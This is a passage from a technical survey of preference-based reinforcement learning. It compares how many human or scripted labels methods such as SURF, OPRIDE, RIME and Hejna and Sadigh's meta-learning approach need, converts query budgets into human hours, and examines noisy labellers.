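| SURF | 400 | 60 | 48,000 | matched |
| PEBBLE, as SURF's baseline | 400 | 50 | 40,000 | far behind |

SURF uses 84% fewer labels but only 4% fewer labelled steps, because its clips are longer. The saving in human time lies somewhere between. If a person took three seconds to compare a pair of 10-step clips and five seconds for a pair of 60-step clips, the original budget would take 125 minutes and SURF's would take 33 (own calculation). Showing PEBBLE's teacher longer clips could achieve part of that saving on its own.

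The figure of 2,500 is also only an upper limit, because it was the smallest budget that Lee and colleagues tried on Meta-world. With 50-step clips, PEBBLE may need far fewer. In Liang and colleagues' tests, it succeeded with 500 queries in 86% of attempts at the related task of closing a window. The two Window Open experiments also differed in that Lee and colleagues chose queries by entropy instead of disagreement and averaged over ten runs instead of five.

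SURF may still add something even though the numbers of labelled steps are equal. In the 2017 experiments, longer clips were less informative per step, so matching the older result is harder with 60-step clips than with 10-step clips. The last row of the table is better evidence that SURF learns more from 400 answers, because the number of queries is the same and the clip lengths are nearly the same, although SURF's teacher still judged 20% more steps (own calculation). Calculating how many queries SURF saves would require knowing how many PEBBLE needs to match it with clips of the same length.

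### How a reward model confirms its own errors

The threshold removes only pairs on which the model has low confidence, so its confident mistakes remain. Suppose that in all the labelled clips, the Walkers that leaned forward were also the ones that moved forward, and the model learned to reward leaning. Later the agent starts diving headlong. No label covers a dive, but the model predicts a reward of 0.5 per timestep for it and 0.3 for a careful first step. Over 60 timesteps, the predicted totals differ by 12, far above either threshold (own calculation). The program therefore gives the pair a pseudo-label that favours the dive and trains the model on it. Diving now earns more reward, so the agent dives more often, and the buffer fills with dives that yield more pseudo-labels in their favour.

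Choosing queries by disagreement makes this error harder to catch, because clips that all three networks misjudge in the same way are unlikely to be sent to the teacher and likely to get a pseudo-label. Using a few queries on randomly chosen recent clips would give the teacher a chance to see the error.

Even if the model's probabilities were exactly right, up to 1% of the pseudo-labels accepted at a threshold of 0.99 would be wrong. With 100 unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, there could be as many wrong pseudo-labels as real labels (own calculation). There is also little reason to expect the probabilities to be right on behaviour unlike anything in the labelled clips.

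*LEASE* (2024), which learns from stored data, adds a second test. It keeps a pseudo-label only if the model is confident in the answer and its prediction has low uncertainty. The paper also bounds how far the loss on pseudo-labels can differ from the loss on the true answers. A stricter filter reduces errors but leaves more of the unfamiliar behaviour unlabelled, so that behaviour still needs human labels.

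*STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem, the "similarity trap", in which two almost identical clips can deserve opposite labels. In its example, a person prefers a car that drives straight to one that weaves. If the first car also hits a pedestrian, the preference reverses, although only one step of the clip has changed. Cropping can cause this problem by removing the decisive step while keeping the label. A model whose predictions are still uncertain may also rate the two near-identical clips as equal, and training on that rating teaches it to ignore the difference. Kang and colleagues compare the effect to the rich getting richer, because predictions improve on pairs that are easy to tell apart and get worse on the hard ones.

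Kang and colleagues added four semi-supervised methods, including SURF's pseudo-labelling, to PEBBLE. Three of the four also required the model to give the same prediction when the states were multiplied by a random factor between 0.995 and 1.005. With a scripted teacher and three runs, all four improved PEBBLE on Walker with 100 queries and Quadruped with 1,000. On two manipulation tasks, the three that required consistent predictions did poorly. The researchers attribute this to the need for precision in manipulation, since a small difference in position can decide whether the gripper grasps the object.

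Their remedy, peer regularisation, subtracts a second loss from the usual one, computed by comparing the model's prediction for one pair with the answer recorded for an unrelated pair. If the model predicts 50% for every pair, the two terms cancel and the total is 0. If it assigns 99% probability to every recorded answer, and half the answers favour the first clip and half the second, the total is about −2.3 (own calculation). Training therefore favours confident predictions. This helps to separate similar clips when the recorded answers are correct, but the loss falls just as much when the model confidently predicts a wrong pseudo-label.

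STRAPPER did as well as or better than SURF and PEBBLE on the manipulation tasks, but peer regularisation lowered performance on locomotion. Kang and colleagues suggest that small differences rarely cause failure in locomotion, and that the regularisation makes the agent explore less. When they added errors to the scripted answers on Walker, STRAPPER was steadier than PEBBLE and three other semi-supervised methods. PEBBLE's performance fell more with fewer labels than with less accurate ones.

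### A failed replication and a two-level method

In *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), Liu, Bai and colleagues tested SURF as a baseline for their own algorithm. They used SURF's released code and settings, ten runs, and budgets of 100 queries for Walker and Cheetah and 700 for Quadruped. SURF's return was almost the same as PEBBLE's on all three tasks. Park and colleagues had reported one of their largest gains at the same Walker budget.

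Researchers presenting a new method have little reason to get the best out of an old one, but running the original code with twice as many runs is a serious check. Kang and colleagues' results point the other way, but they come from only three runs. It is therefore unclear whether pseudo-labels help on locomotion, and it would be unwise to halve a labelling budget on the assumption that they do.

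Meta-Reward-Net itself invents no answers. It uses the real ones twice, once to train the reward model as usual and once to check what the critic has learned from the predicted rewards. For the second use, the critic's estimate $Q_\theta$ for the opening step of each clip takes the place of the summed reward:

$$P_\theta[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp Q_\theta(s_0^1,a_0^1)}{\exp Q_\theta(s_0^1,a_0^1)+\exp Q_\theta(s_0^2,a_0^2)}.$$

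The program then adjusts the reward model in four steps:

1. Copy the critic and give the copy one training update with the current predicted rewards.
2. Measure how well the updated copy predicts the teacher's answers.
3. Trace that error back through the update, and change the reward model so that the same update would have produced a better critic.
4. Train the real critic and the policy with the new rewards.

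These methods are called bi-level because an outer problem (finding good rewards) contains an inner one (training an agent on them). The check is approximate because the critic estimates the total reward the current policy will collect from the first step onwards, while the teacher judged only about a second of movement, possibly produced by a much older policy.

With 100 to 10,000 scripted answers, depending on the task, Liu and colleagues' method clearly outperformed PEBBLE and SURF, though on the Meta-world tasks it still did worse than SAC trained on the true reward. When they repeated the comparison on Walker and Door Open with 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 answers, the gaps between the three methods narrowed as the number of answers grew. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE on Walker had also shrunk with more answers. These methods therefore help much more when an agent has too few answers than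 when it has enough.

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) also uses two-level training, with a similar budget of 500 scripted queries per run. The queries are asked in sessions every 20,000 steps, after a period of unsupervised exploration.

### Unlabelled clips without the model's own answers

A reward model can also learn from unlabelled experience without inferring preference labels for it. REED, described earlier, does this by predicting the next state. It can still generalise badly, but it does not train on its own labelling errors. An earlier version of the work, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reports that with 50 labels REED reaches 83% of the reference performance on Quadruped and 66% on Walker. Metcalf and colleagues give the same two figures in their 2024 abstract,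 so the 83%, which doesn't match their results table, may be left over from the earlier version.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the smallest recent budget, 10 scripted labels, in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, VOTP, adds pseudo-labels for pairs sampled from stored data, 10,000 for locomotion and 50,000 for Meta-world. It takes these pseudo-labels from a different network and judges unlabelled clips by how much they look like labelled ones.

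A video model pretrained on large collections of human activity videos turns each clip into a list of numbers. The program then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones by optimal transport, which minimises the total distance between matched clips. Each match has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the teacher preferred clip A to clip B, and the program has to compare two new clips, C and D. The matching gives a weight of 0.4 each to A–C and B–D, and 0.1 each to A–D and B–C. The evidence that C is better is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the evidence for D is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference is 0.15 out of a possible 0.25, which gives a score of 0.6 in favour of C (own calculation). With ten labelled pairs, the program adds up the differences from all ten and drops new pairs whose score is too close to zero.

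The reward model plays no part in this matching, so its errors can't feed back into the pseudo-labels, but the matching can make errors of its own. Luu and colleagues drop the low-scoring pairs to limit the harm from inaccurate pseudo-labels, but the similarity trap remains, because a wrong match can also score highly. On Sweep Into, for example, a clip in which the object drops into the hole may look much like one in which it stops at the edge.

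Luu and colleagues report that VOTP outperforms earlier methods for stored data when labels are few, and that it learned useful rewards on a real robot arm. Ten answers take a person less than a minute, but they are not comparable with SURF's 100 or 400, because VOTP's clips existed before the first query. The labels did not have to cover new behaviour from an agent that was still exploring.

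## Using earlier tasks, stored data or another model's labels

Some papers report that an agent learned a task from between 10 and 100 queries, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in most of the experiments so far. Before the first query, these agents had labels from other tasks, recordings of useful behaviour, or access to a network trained on other data. When that preparation is counted, one of these methods used more labels than the method it improved on. On some stored datasets, an agent can also do well with no labels, so results from a small number of queries need to be compared with results from a run without any.

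### Meta-training on earlier tasks

A reward model that has learned what opening a window or a drawer looks like should need fewer answers to learn what opening a door looks like. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, built a method on this idea:

1. Collect comparisons on many earlier tasks.
2. Search for starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to any one of those tasks.
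3. On the new task, ask a batch of queries on which three reward models disagree.
4. Reset the reward models to the starting weights and adapt them to all the answers so far.
5. Relabel the stored experience, train the policy with SAC, and return to step 3.

The second step uses an algorithm called MAML, for model-agnostic meta-learning. Let $\psi$ be the starting weights, $\mathcal D_i$ the labels for earlier task $i$, and $\mathcal L$ the usual cross-entropy loss. The update is

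$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi \mathcal L(\psi,\mathcal D_i),\ \mathcal D_i\big).$$

The inner expression, $\psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi\mathcal L$, gives the model's weights after one training step on task $i$. MAML therefore scores the starting weights by how well the model predicts after adapting, not before. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes.

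Resetting the model in step 4 also matters. When the model started from the same weights but then trained normally, without resetting, the agents generally did better than with PEBBLE but worse than with the full method.

### Twenty times fewer queries, after 1.5 million

Hejna and Sadigh tested their agents on six Meta-World tasks that the reward model had not seen, with a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest feedback budget. A scripted teacher gave the feedback. Over five runs per task, the agents matched SAC trained on the true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the reduced budget. Halving that budget made almost no difference to Hejna and Sadigh's agents on three of the tasks.

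Some of the reduction comes from longer clips. Hejna and Sadigh used 25-step segments on Meta-World, while the original PEBBLE experiments used 10-step ones, so a twentieth of the queries contains an eighth of the labelled steps (own calculation). But they also reran PEBBLE with its full original budgets, apparently with the longer segments, and their method still did at least as well, so longer clips don't explain all of the saving on the new task. A twentieth of 50,000 queries is still 2,500, so the hardest tasks need far more than tens of queries.

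The preparation used far more comparisons. The reward model trained on ten earlier tasks, each in 25 variations with different object positions, with 6,000 labelled comparisons per variation. A person would need between 1,250 and 2,080 hours to label all 1.5 million comparisons (own calculation). If people labelled them and each new task then saved 47,500 queries, the total saved would exceed the 1.5 million after 32 new tasks (own calculation).

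A program computed the answers for the earlier tasks from their reward functions, so people did not have to provide them. Hejna and Sadigh suggest another source that needs no human labels, for tasks that have a working policy but no reward function: assume that a policy trained for a task behaves better on that task than policies trained for others. Either way, somebody has already solved the earlier tasks, and scripted policies that could do them generated much of the data.

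The same pattern holds for locomotion on a smaller scale. After the reward model had trained on 400,000 scripted comparisons about ten other speeds (own calculation), a Cheetah learned to run at 1.5 metres per second from about 100 queries, while PEBBLE did not come close with 1,000.

A newer method uses far fewer labels from earlier tasks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model on 6,000 comparisons from three Meta-World tasks, with a written reason for each preference, and tests it on those tasks and a new one. A person could answer that many comparisons in five to eight hours, not counting the time to write the reasons (own calculation).

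### Trials with people

Hejna and Sadigh first tested their method with one expert user, who knew preference-based learning and both benchmarks. For each task, this user trained four agents side by side, two with PEBBLE and two with the new method. Each session, including waits for training, took about 22 minutes for moving a point to a target, 28 for Reacher, 45 for closing a window and an hour for closing a door.

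Human answers caused problems that scripted ones had not. Clips chosen by disagreement often looked identical to the user, so the researchers added a skip button and mixed in more random pairs. Skipped queries still counted towards the budget. On the two manipulation tasks, the user skipped less and answered more accurately with the new method, probably because the pretrained reward had already led the arm to interact with the object. PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window.

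PEBBLE did make progress on closing the door, which an agent can do by slamming the arm into it. The pretrained reward model favoured grasping the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this task as a case where pretraining constrains the new reward too much. They expect training from scratch to work better when a task is very different from the earlier ones.

Four users then taught the Reacher arm, giving 48 answers per agent. All four got better results from the new method than from PEBBLE. Before any user answered, the reward model had trained on 48,000 scripted comparisons about 12 other target positions, or 1,000 for every human answer (own calculation). Performance began to fall when a user agreed with the true reward on fewer than 75% of pairs, though four users are too few to estimate that threshold precisely.

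### Searching among known tasks

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also meta-trains the policy. In its method, ANOLE, the policy takes a short list of numbers describing the task as an extra input. Given such a description, a second network predicts which of two trajectories a teacher would prefer. To learn a new task, ANOLE draws a pool of candidate descriptions and uses the teacher's preferences between trajectories to find the right one.

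If every answer were correct and ruled out half of the candidate descriptions, ten answers would be enough to single out one from 1,024 (own calculation). Because people make mistakes, ANOLE chooses the candidate that disagrees with the fewest answers, so one wrong answer need not eliminate the right candidate.

The low query count depends on using tasks that have the same robot and physics and differ only in their reward. If no candidate reward describes what the person wants, further answers can only identify the least bad one.

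### Ten queries about stored behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded experience, without letting the agent act during training. It suits preference learning because the recordings provide varied clips before the first query, as reward-free exploration does for PEBBLE. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report strong results on Meta-World from ten queries, which cover 1,000 labelled steps (own calculation).

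OPRIDE trains two reward models on the answers so far, and then for each a value function, which estimates total future reward as PEBBLE's critic does. The program next looks for the two clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that maximise

$$\big|\,\big(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2)\big)\,\big|.$$

Suppose $V_1$ gives clip A a value of 10 and clip B a value of 3, while $V_2$ gives them 4 and 7. The score is |6 − (−4)| = 10, and the two functions rank the clips differently. If $V_2$ gave B a value of −3 instead, the score would be |6 − 6| = 0. The two functions would still give each clip different values, but both would put A ahead by 7, so the query would be pointless (own calculation).

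Like the preference for recent clips that Hu, Li and colleagues proposed, this rule avoids queries that improve the reward model but not the policy. Yang and colleagues give the example of two actions with very uncertain rewards that both end in a dead end. A rule based on reward would compare them, although no good policy would choose either.

After the tenth answer, OPRIDE labels the whole dataset with the average predicted reward and trains the final policy. It lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of each batch where the value estimates vary most. A reward ten steps ahead then counts for 3% of its size instead of 90% (own calculation), which limits the damage from rewards the model has overestimated.

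The table gives normalised returns averaged over 24 Meta-World tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. All methods received ten scripted answers and used the same offline learning algorithm.

| Method | Average score (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| OPRIDE | 61 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 53 |
| Preference Transformer | 36 |
| OPRL | 33 |

The method of choosing queries made a large difference on some tasks. On Sweep, OPRIDE scored 79, compared with 29 for random queries and 18 for queries chosen by reward disagreement. On Reach, all three scored between 83 and 88.

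Ten queries were not enough on Push, where the score rose from 51 with 10 queries to 77 with 20 and 83 with 30, then barely changed up to 100. A person could still answer 20 or 30 queries in a minute or two, not counting the waits between questions while the program retrained. Yang and colleagues collected human answers only for Atari games.

The dataset for each task holds 1,000 trajectories. Fifty come from a scripted policy that solves the task, with noise added to its actions. The other 950 come from a version of the same policy that acts at random 80% of the time, so even these include many of the scripted policy's actions. The ten answers help the program find and combine good behaviour that is already in the recordings. For a new robot skill, no such recordings exist until someone has programmed or demonstrated the skill.

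### Good policies from wrong rewards

Stored data can contain so much information about the task that the reward hardly matters. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on standard datasets, replacing the true reward for many of them with zero, random numbers or its negative. On several datasets, the agents trained on these wrong rewards did well and sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward.

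The explanation lies in how offline algorithms handle ignorance. They can't try out an action to see what happens, so many of them penalise actions that would lead to states missing from the data. If $c(s,a)$ is 1 for a step outside the data and 0 for one inside, then an agent with the wrong reward $\tilde r$ in effect solves

$$\max_\pi\ V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0,$$

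where $V^\pi$ is the expected discounted total under policy $\pi$. With a reward of zero, only the constraint is left, and the agent learns to stay within the recorded behaviour.

In the Hopper data, that is often enough. Recordings stop when the robot falls, so the long ones show a robot that stayed upright and kept moving. An agent whose training favors staying in familiar states for as long as possible learns not to fall, whatever its reward. Li and colleagues found a similar effect on 15 Meta-World tasks, where a scripted policy and noisy copies of it generated all the data.

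The effect was weak where the data contained many ways to survive. All Cheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate their quality, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour they had copied. Datasets that mixed many policies also required a better reward.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already run into this problem when choosing tests for OPRL, their own method. They compared the true reward with a constant one on 17 datasets and measured how much was lost:

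$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(\text{true} - \text{best uninformed score},\ 0\big)}{\text{true} - \text{worst uninformed score}}.$$

The uninformed scores come from a reward of zero, a constant reward equal to the dataset's average, and a random policy. On a small maze in which the agent pushes a ball to a target, a policy trained on the true reward scored 104.4, the best uninformed option 56.5 and the worst 49.5. Degradation is the true reward's lead over the best option divided by its lead over the worst, which here is 47.9 / 54.9, or 87%. Degradation was between 0 and 1.2% on all five Hopper datasets. Only five of the 17 datasets reached the 20% that Shin and colleagues required for their main tests.

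On the maze, OPRL scored 93.5 after ten scripted answers, compared with 13 for a constant reward, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the true reward scores 100 (own calculations). Six volunteers also taught the agent to reach a target in a larger maze. The best version scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 or less for rewards of zero or a constant. But each volunteer answered 100 queries, and the program then chose from that pool. These results support small feedback budgets for moving a ball through a maze, a task whose state has only four numbers.

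A zero-query baseline matters for other small budgets too. Luu and colleagues' VOTP method learned from ten labels, which were scripted for every dataset except a Hopper one recorded from a partly trained agent, where they were human. On the corresponding dataset, Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward worked slightly better than the true one, while Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards were generally worse. Those two studies used different algorithms, so a zero-query baseline has to use the same algorithm as the method it is compared with.

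### OPRIDE against no queries

Yang and colleagues report such a baseline for seven of their 24 Meta-World tasks. The table also includes the paper's scores for Preference Transformer with ten answers.

| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | Preference Transformer, 10 queries | OPRIDE, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee Push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
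| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 |
| Push Wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 74.8 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 8.0 | 78.5 |

OPRIDE's answers clearly helped on Coffee Push and Sweep. On Push, using ten answers raised the score by less than two points over a reward of zero, and on Soccer even the reversed reward came close to OPRIDE's score. On average over the seven tasks, a reward of zero gave 61% of OPRIDE's score (own calculation).

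With ten answers, Preference Transformer and OPRL both scored below the agent with no answers on six of the seven tasks (own comparison). A reward model trained on very few labels can apparently lead an agent away from the good recordings it would otherwise have stayed close to. Beating these two methods at ten queries is therefore a weak test, and the comparison with zero reward is more informative.

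The zero-reward scores are uncertain. Shin and colleagues show that one common offline algorithm copies the behavior in its data when every reward is zero, and the same reasoning suggests that OPRIDE's algorithm should too. Yet a separate table in the OPRIDE paper gives plain copying a score of 1.2 on Push, where zero reward scored 57.5. The paper's main text says the zero-reward runs used OPRIDE's own offline algorithm, but its appendix lists the code released by Li and colleagues, which may explain the gap. The ten answers on Push added almost nothing if the correct zero-reward score is 57.5, but nearly the entire score if it is 1.2.

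Yang and colleagues argue that their data are harder than those of Li and colleagues because only 5% comes directly from the noisy scripted policy. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the problem by using Meta-World datasets on which agents cannot learn from random or constant rewards. Small label budgets produce weaker results on such data. On some of these datasets, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports success rates of 25% with 500 labels and 65% with the true reward for closing a box, 60% and 85% for sweeping, and 50% and 65% for hammering.

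### Answers from a vision-language model

A pretrained model can also answer the queries. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Given two camera images of the scene and a written description of the goal, the model picks the image closer to that goal. The reward model is then trained on these choices in the usual way. A person writes the description but doesn't have to answer any comparisons.

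The labels in that work were more reliable when the two images showed clearly different amounts of progress. But pairs showing similar progress matter most late in training, when all the clips look fairly good. A still image also can't show how fast a Cheetah is running, though it can show that a drawer is open. Single frames have the same drawback when a person labels them.

Hejna and Sadigh's users began to get worse results at 75% agreement, which is a rough guide to how accurate such a labeller has to be. A labelling model's mistakes may do more harm than a person's at the same accuracy, because a model that misreads one camera angle will probably misread it every time, and the reward model will learn the error as if it were a preference.

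Checking the model's labels still requires some human work. If a person labels 100 of the same pairs and agrees with the model on 80, the true rate of agreement probably lies between 72% and 88% (own calculation). Labelling those pairs takes five to eight minutes, and the person should repeat the check as the agent's behaviour changes.

### What each method had before its first query

The query counts below refer to the new task. The totals for earlier comparisons are own calculations.

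| Method | Queries on the new task | Prior data or training | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh, Meta-World | a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget | 1.5 million scripted comparisons on 10 tasks | program |
| Hejna and Sadigh, Cheetah | about 100 | 400,000 scripted comparisons on 10 speeds | program |
| Hejna and Sadigh, Reacher | 48 | 48,000 scripted comparisons on 12 targets | four people |
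| ANOLE | a budget fixed in advance | a policy and preference predictor meta-trained on related tasks | an error-prone oracle |
| OPRL, small maze | 10 | 1 million recorded steps | program |
| OPRIDE, Meta-World | 10 | 1,000 trajectories per task, made with a policy that solves it | program |
| VOTP | 10 | recorded behaviour and a pretrained video model | program, except on one Hopper dataset |
| RL-VLM-F | 0 from people | a pretrained vision-language model and a written goal | vision-language model |

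## Converting a simulated budget into human hours

Most published budgets count answers from a scripted teacher. A person will usually need to give more answers to teach the same behaviour, and each answer takes several seconds. A budget of 10,000 scripted answers therefore means at least 11 hours of human work at four seconds an answer, and can easily mean 50.

### The conversion formula

Let $N$ be the published number of scripted answers and $s$ the seconds a person takes per pair. Let $\eta$ be the efficiency of human answers, so that $\eta = 0.5$ means two human answers do the work of one scripted answer. If the person skips a share $q$ of the pairs and $R$ runs need fresh labels, then

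$$\text{hours} = R \cdot \frac{N}{\eta\,(1-q)} \cdot \frac{s}{3600}.$$

The table applies the formula to 10,000 queries at four seconds a pair, adding one correction at a time (own calculation).

| Assumption added | Pairs shown | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 11 |
| Human answers are half as efficient | 20,000 | 22 |
| The person skips one pair in ten | 22,200 | 25 |
| The first run fails and a second is needed | 44,400 | 49 |

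At half efficiency, the 42 to 69 hours for PEBBLE's largest budget of 50,000 queries become 83 to 139 (own calculation).

All the inputs are uncertain. The usual figure of three to five seconds per answer and the range of 0.5 to 1 for $\eta$ both come from the 2017 experiments. In *LEMUR*, two teachers each answered 200 queries about a simulated Cheetah in under 30 minutes, spread over eight sessions. That is at most nine seconds per query, so 10,000 queries would take up to 25 hours (own calculation).

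### How B-Pref simulates imperfect judges

Measuring $\eta$ directly requires human and scripted runs of the same experiment, which few researchers can afford. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues instead built faults into the scripted teacher. Their general teacher prefers segment $i$ to segment $j$ with probability

$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^i,a_t^i)\big)}{\sum_{k\in\{i,j\}}\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^k,a_t^k)\big)},$$

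where $r$ is the true reward and $H$ the segment length. The constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the better segment, from pure guessing at $\beta = 0$ to no errors as $\beta$ goes to infinity. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives early steps less weight. These settings define the five imperfect teachers:

| Teacher | Change |
|---|---|
| Stoc (random) | $\beta = 1$ |
| Myopic (short-sighted) | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
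| Mistake | reverses the correct answer with probability $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
| Skip | gives no answer if both segments total less than $\delta$ |
| Equal (indifferent) | declares a tie if the totals differ by less than $\delta$ |

The threshold $\delta = 0.1 \cdot \frac{H}{T} R_{\text{avg}}$ rises as the agent improves, where $H$ is the clip length, $T$ is the episode length and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's current average return. For a Walker that earns 600 per episode, an average 50-step clip earns 30, so $\delta$ is 3. Equal then labels two clips as tied if their returns differ by less than 3, and Skip leaves a pair unlabeled only if both clips earn less than 3 (own calculation).

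The accuracy of the random teacher, Stoc, depends on the scale of the benchmark's reward. Suppose one clip is better by 1% of the maximum reward at every step. On DMControl, with 50 steps and rewards up to 1, the totals differ by 0.5 and Stoc picks the better clip 62% of the time. On Meta-world, with 25 steps and rewards up to 10, they differ by 2.5 and it picks the better clip 92% of the time (own calculation). Robustness to Stoc is therefore a weaker claim on Meta-world.

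### How much each fault costs

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 method on two DMControl tasks, Walker and Quadruped, with budgets of 500 to 2,000 queries, and on two Meta-world tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into, with 10,000 or 20,000. They ran each setting ten times. Both methods learned fairly well from the perfect, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which give wrong answers.

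*RIME* gives figures for PEBBLE with most of these teachers. The table shows returns for Walker and Quadruped and success rates in percent for the other two tasks. A dash marks a combination with no figure.

| Task | Perfect | Equal | Skip | Myopic | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 | 431 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | – | 125 |
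| Button Press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 93 | 22 |
| Hammer | 37 | 53 | 55 | 48 | – | 9 |

Wrong answers reduce return by far the most. When 30% of answers were wrong, the Walker agents lost half their return and the Quadruped agents lost four fifths (own calculation), even though they had at least twice as many labels as the setup uses at low error rates. Short-sightedness caused a clear loss only in Walker.

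Ties and skips did no harm and may have helped. The differences on Quadruped and Hammer are smaller than the spread between runs, but Lee and colleagues also found on Quadruped that the teacher that marked ties and the one that skipped queries were both more useful than the perfect teacher. This is probably because a perfect teacher always picks a winner, so the reward model learns to exaggerate differences that hardly matter. Human judges should therefore have buttons for "equal" and "can't tell".

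B-Pref also compared ways of choosing queries on Quadruped, where disagreement and entropy sampling again did best. Coverage sampling, which picks pairs as unlike one another as possible, was no better than random choice and took longer to compute. With the Equal teacher, queries chosen for uncertainty produced more ties than the others but still led to higher returns, so frequent ties from a judge may mean that the program is choosing the right queries.

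Asking more of the queries early or late in training made little difference in most of the environments, so the schedule can largely follow the judge's availability.

### Filtering out wrong answers

The 2017 system assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten. Lee and colleagues applied the corresponding correction to PEBBLE by replacing labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, but this brought only marginal gains with the Mistake teacher. RIME goes further by filtering individual labels for reliability.

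Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the teacher chose. RIME trains on an answer only if

$$-\ln p \;<\; -\ln\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho + \beta_t\, s_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels it accepted at the last update and $s_{\text{KL}}$ is the standard deviation of $-\ln p$ across the labels. The weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and $s_{\text{KL}}$ is 0.5, RIME at first rejects answers that the model considers less than 2.1% likely, and later those below 5.8% (own calculation). If $p$ is below 0.001, it reverses the answer and trains on the reversed label.

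This carries the same risk as pseudo-labels, because a model that was not trained on a behaviour can classify a correct answer about it as a mistake. RIME reduces the risk by starting with a tolerant threshold and a pretrained reward model.

The next table shows the results with 30% wrong answers. ADT is a simpler method that drops the labels with the largest losses, up to 30% of them.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with ADT | RIME |
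|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 431 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 125 | 295 | 301 |
| Button Press | 22 | 74 | 80 |
| Hammer | 9 | 38 | 59 |

RIME recovered about 70% of the performance lost to wrong answers on Walker, 36% on Quadruped and 74% on Button Press, relative to PEBBLE with perfect answers (own calculation). ADT came close on two tasks, but its 30% limit happened to equal the true error rate, which nobody knows in advance for a human judge.

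Filtering doesn't remove the need for more labels, and information theory gives a rough estimate of how many more. An answer that is wrong at random with probability $\epsilon$ carries at most $1 - H(\epsilon)$ bits about the correct answer, where $H$ is the entropy used earlier for choosing queries. If we use this bound as the efficiency $\eta$, we get the following estimates for a budget of 10,000 queries at four seconds each (own calculation).

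| Wrong answers | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed to replace one perfect answer | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 21 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 | 40 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 | 94 |

By this estimate, an increase from 10% to 20% wrong answers doubles the number of labels needed. The RIME results are consistent with this on two tasks. On Walker, 500 labels with 10% errors gave a return of 909, and 1,000 labels with 20% errors gave 894. On Quadruped, 2,000 labels with 10% errors gave 484, and 4,000 with 20% errors gave 477. On Button Press, doubling the labels did not make up for the extra errors.

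A method with a very low scripted budget may need a larger correction for human error than PEBBLE does. In the RIME tests on Walker, PEBBLE scored 692 on average across five label error rates up to 30%. Three methods designed to need fewer labels scored lower: RUNE 584, Meta-Reward-Net 537 and SURF 211. These are a competitor's reruns, but they used the original code and ten runs each.

Human mistakes are probably not random. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes a teacher who is unsure about close pairs from one who errs equally often on easy and hard pairs, producing labels "that no reward function can explain". Tired or inattentive people may resemble the second kind at times, but most human errors presumably fall on close pairs, where they do less damage. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier noise-resistant methods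 had shown good results when every label was equally likely to be reversed. If a person consistently misreads one kind of movement, errors are no longer spread evenly, and a filter meant to remove wrong labels may learn the misreading and discard the correct ones.

### Labels from people outside the research team

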